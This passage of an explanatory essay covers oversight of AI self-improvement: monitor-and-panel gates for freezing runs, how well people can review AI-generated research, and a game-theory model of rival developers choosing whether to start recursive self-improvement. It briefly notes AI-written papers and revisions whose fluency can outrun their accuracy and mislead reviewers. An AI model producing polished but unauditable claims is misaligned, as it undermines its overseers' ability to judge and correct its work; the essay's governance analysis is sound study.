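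Any monitor could freeze a run, but only a person from an external review panel could restart it. This keeps the decision away from the developer's own staff, who would be under pressure to resume. Ginns and colleagues tested the arrangement on paper against five incidents, each based on something AI systems have done in experiments, and it stopped three before they took effect. This test is a useful check of the design, but it can't show how people would judge real proposals or whether two real monitors would make the same mistakes.

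Human judgment has one theoretical advantage, since the limit that Moser and colleagues proved for automated gates doesn't apply to people. But that doesn't show that people judge well, and they can easily give up the advantage. If an engineer approves whatever satisfies a fixed checklist that a program could also apply, her gate has the same limits as the program. If she always accepts the AI monitor's recommendation, the monitor is the actual gate. Her involvement adds something only when she uses her own knowledge or doubts, for instance by noticing that the checklist omits a new kind of failure.

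### How well people review AI's work

There is little direct evidence about how well people can do this. Chen and colleagues identify measuring self-improvement well enough for governance as the most neglected niche in their field. They also find that automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit. An engineer deciding whether to approve a new training method based on such a paper may find it convincing without being able to tell whether the result is true.

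One study in the survey suggests why repeated revision could make this harder. Nine language models revised their own literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, while accuracy to the original improved less, and less consistently. The study didn't test readers, but a reader who judges by polish would overestimate the progress.

Anthropic's retrospective test of its automated reviewer supports using AI to help people review. The test can't show how often people miss bugs, because it started with bugs they had already missed. Working out that rate would also require counting the bugs people caught.

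A company could measure this by slipping changes with known faults into its reviewers' ordinary work. If a reviewer caught 30 out of 50, she would be missing about 40% of faults of that kind. The test would be harder to run on proposals for a successor, because people can plant only faults they already understand, and Conitzer is worried about faults they don't.

### When a rival might start first

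Even an approver who judges a proposal correctly may feel that she can't refuse it, because a rival will go ahead anyway. Many people describe this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Conitzer tests this description with a simple game. Two players, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1, and the other player gains nothing from it. Each process also causes expected damage r, which both players suffer equally.

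Suppose first that the damage adds up, so that two processes cause damage of 2r. Player A's payoffs are:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| **A holds back** | −r | 0 |

Whatever B does, starting changes A's payoff by 1 − r, so A does better by starting if r is below 1. The same is true for B. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r. When r is above ½, this is less than the 0 each would get if both held back. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between ½ and 1. At r = ¾, for example, both start and each gets −½.

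Outside that range there is no dilemma. At r = ¼, both start and each gains ½, so neither wishes they had held back. At r = 3/2, starting leaves a player ½ worse off whatever the other does. A sensible player then holds back without any agreement, and someone who starts has misjudged the risk to themselves.

Conitzer then supposes that the damage doesn't add up, perhaps because either every such process would end humanity or none would, and nobody knows which. A second process then adds no danger, so A gets 1 − r if both start. If B starts, A gains 1 by starting too, because the damage is the same either way. If B holds back, A gains by starting only if r is below 1. With r below 1, both start and both benefit, so this version is never a Prisoner's Dilemma.

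When r is above 1, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which each player does best by doing what the other does. At r = 3/2, each gets 0 if both hold back and −½ if both start, but a player who holds back while the other starts gets −3/2, the worst result. Conitzer compares the players to neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles there alone, but each might as well enjoy some if the other is lighting them anyway. He suspects that people could end up in this position out of habit, because they always lit candles when the candles were small.

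He thinks the truth probably lies between these two versions. The table also includes a case in which a second process causes half as much extra damage as the first, with the payoffs otherwise unchanged.

| Extra damage from a second process | Both gain by starting | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Holding back is always better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the first | r below ½ | r from ½ to 1 | Never | r above 1 |
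| Half as much | r below ⅔ | r from ⅔ to 1 | r from 1 to 2 | r above 2 |
| None | r below 1 | Never | r above 1 | Never |

These differences affect what people would need in order to refuse. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by breaking a promise to hold back, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties. In a Stag Hunt, each side wants to hold back as long as the other does, so reliable evidence of the other's restraint could be enough. If holding back is always better, people mainly need an accurate idea of the risk.

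The players may also disagree about r. Suppose A believes r is ¼ and starts, while B believes it is 3/2. If the damage adds up in full, B still does better by holding back. If it doesn't add up at all, B starts too, because B expects −½ from starting and −3/2 from holding back. One optimistic developer can then draw in a rival who thinks the whole project is a mistake.

Conitzer's game leaves out a good deal. Developers don't all face the same damage or benefits, a lead may be worth more than 1 to whoever gets it, and companies decide repeatedly and can respond to one another. There is also no actual button to press. Conitzer points out that people could create a sharp decision by defining a clear red line, which would also make it easier for each side to see whether the other had crossed it.

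### Refusing alone

A rival's conduct can weaken the restrictions a developer places on itself. In 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It added that it would not do so lightly and would keep its safeguards more protective. The clause concerned releases, not self-improvement.

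In 2026 OpenAI nevertheless stopped some work on its own. It halted reinforcement learning on its latest model for two weeks in the summer and put its largest planned run on hold. After the September incident it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. So restraint is possible despite rivalry. But these pauses were short and followed security failures that threatened OpenAI itself, so they are weak evidence about whether a company would refuse a successor that promised a decisive lead.

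OpenAI has since proposed common limits for developers, partly because a company that limits itself alone can fall behind. The proposal does not specify where the first limit lies or what evidence a developer would need to pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Ginns and colleagues think a complete halt would require agreement from every leading developer in every major jurisdiction and a way to verify compliance, and they see no sign of such an agreement.

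Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's restraint looked genuine. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, he said how long it lasted and how strong it was would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. Shared rules could relieve the market pressure, but a rival's promise that its successor AI is aligned gives little assurance if nobody can check it.
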